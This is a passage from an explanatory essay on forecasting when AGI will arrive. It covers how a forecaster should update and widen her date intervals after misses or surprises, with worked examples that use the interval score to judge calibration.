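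This mistake is easy to make because a forecaster who lets a spreadsheet move her dates may not feel that she has responded to the miss, and may then respond again by judgement. To avoid this, she can ask whether her forecast already included her reason for adding width, as it usually did if the reason is "progress may be slower than I hoped".

A forecaster may see something that all of her hypotheses had made very unlikely, as when METR reported an acceleration that the August 2026 model had almost ruled out. Conditioning then only shifts probability among poor explanations. She can prepare by keeping a small probability for "my model is wrong in some way I haven't thought of", with a very wide range of dates attached. Suppose she gives this 5%, and then sees a result that had a 1% chance under her model and a 30% chance under the vague alternative. The alternative's probability rises to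 about 61%, and her interval widens sharply without any adjustment by hand. If the result had been equally likely under both, the alternative's probability would have stayed at 5%.

### What extra width costs

Wider intervals are also harder to prove wrong. A forecaster might give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by one date, then 25% by a second date when the first passes, and 10% by a third when the second passes. The first miss can count against her by at most 2 to 1, the second by 1.33 to 1, and the third by 1.11 to 1. Each forecast may be honest, but her critics have much less chance to show that she was mistaken.

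The *interval score* makes her pay for this protection. For an interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α,

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the interval.

Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each year of width adds one point and each year of a miss adds ten. A four-year interval scores 4 if it contains the outcome and 4 + 30 = 34 if it misses by three years. A 20-year interval that contains the outcome scores 20. If those are the only two possible results for the four-year interval, its average score is below 20 as long as its chance of missing is below 53%.

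The factor of ten gives the forecaster a reason to report the interval she believes. Moving the upper end a year later loses her one point for certain, but saves her ten points if AGI arrives after that. This is worth doing only if the chance of a later arrival is above 10%. Her best upper end is therefore the date by which she thinks AGI has a 90% chance of having arrived. By the same reasoning, her best lower end is the date by which she thinks that chance is 10%.

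With this score, she can estimate whether widening her interval would help. Suppose that beyond her upper end the chance of AGI is 10% a year, and she adds five years. If she was right to leave a 10% chance for later dates, the change worsens her expected score by about 1.1 points. If she should have left 20%, it improves her score by about 2.8. Adding the five years therefore improves her expected score if she thinks there is more than about a 29% chance that 20% is correct. People's intervals are often too narrow, so a forecaster with no record of good calibration could reasonably think so, while one whose earlier intervals have held up may not.

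The law of total variance applies to variance, not to interval width, and in unusual cases an 80% interval can widen after every possible piece of news. Suppose a forecaster gives 89% to 2030, 5.5% to 2028 and 5.5% to 2040, so both ends of her interval are in 2030. She expects news that will rule out either 2028 or 2040 and double the probability of the other. Her interval will become 2028–2030 if 2028 remains possible, or 2030–2040 if 2040 does. Both are wider than her current interval, yet her expected score improves from 6.6 to an average of 6.0. So an interval that keeps widening doesn't by itself prove that she is incoherent, but she should never expect news to make her best available score worse on average.

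An AGI forecast can't be given a final score until AGI arrives. Until then, a missed interval has only a minimum score, which rises by ten points a year. If AGI never arrives, the penalty for any finite interval grows without limit, which is another reason to report the probability of "never" separately. Critics also need the forecaster's original interval, because she avoids the penalty if she replaces it after each miss and people remember only the latest version.

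### Surprises at the early end

When a forecast date passes without AGI, the natural response is to move the upper end of the interval later and leave the lower end alone. The executives did something similar when the market's return was above their interval. They widened the part above their central forecast by 38% and the part below it by 13%, in the analysis that adjusted for differences between executives and between survey dates.

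It is reasonable to widen the interval somewhat more on the late side, because a late milestone is evidence of slow progress as well as of large errors. But in the model with an unknown standard deviation, an error in either direction widens the interval on both sides. Someone who learns only that she is bad at predicting AI has as much reason to doubt her early dates as her late ones. The Bio Anchors forecast put AGI too late, and forecasters who moved their dates later in 2025 then saw faster progress than they expected in 2026.

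Suppose that after conditioning, a forecaster's median wait is five years and her 80% interval runs from 18 months to 18 years. She decides that she has underestimated her errors and raises the upper end by half, to 27 years. If she widens the lower end by the same factor, it moves from 18 months to 12. This six-month change is much harder to see on a chart than the nine extra years, but it leaves a third less time for anyone who has to be ready by the date on which AGI has a 10% chance of having arrived.
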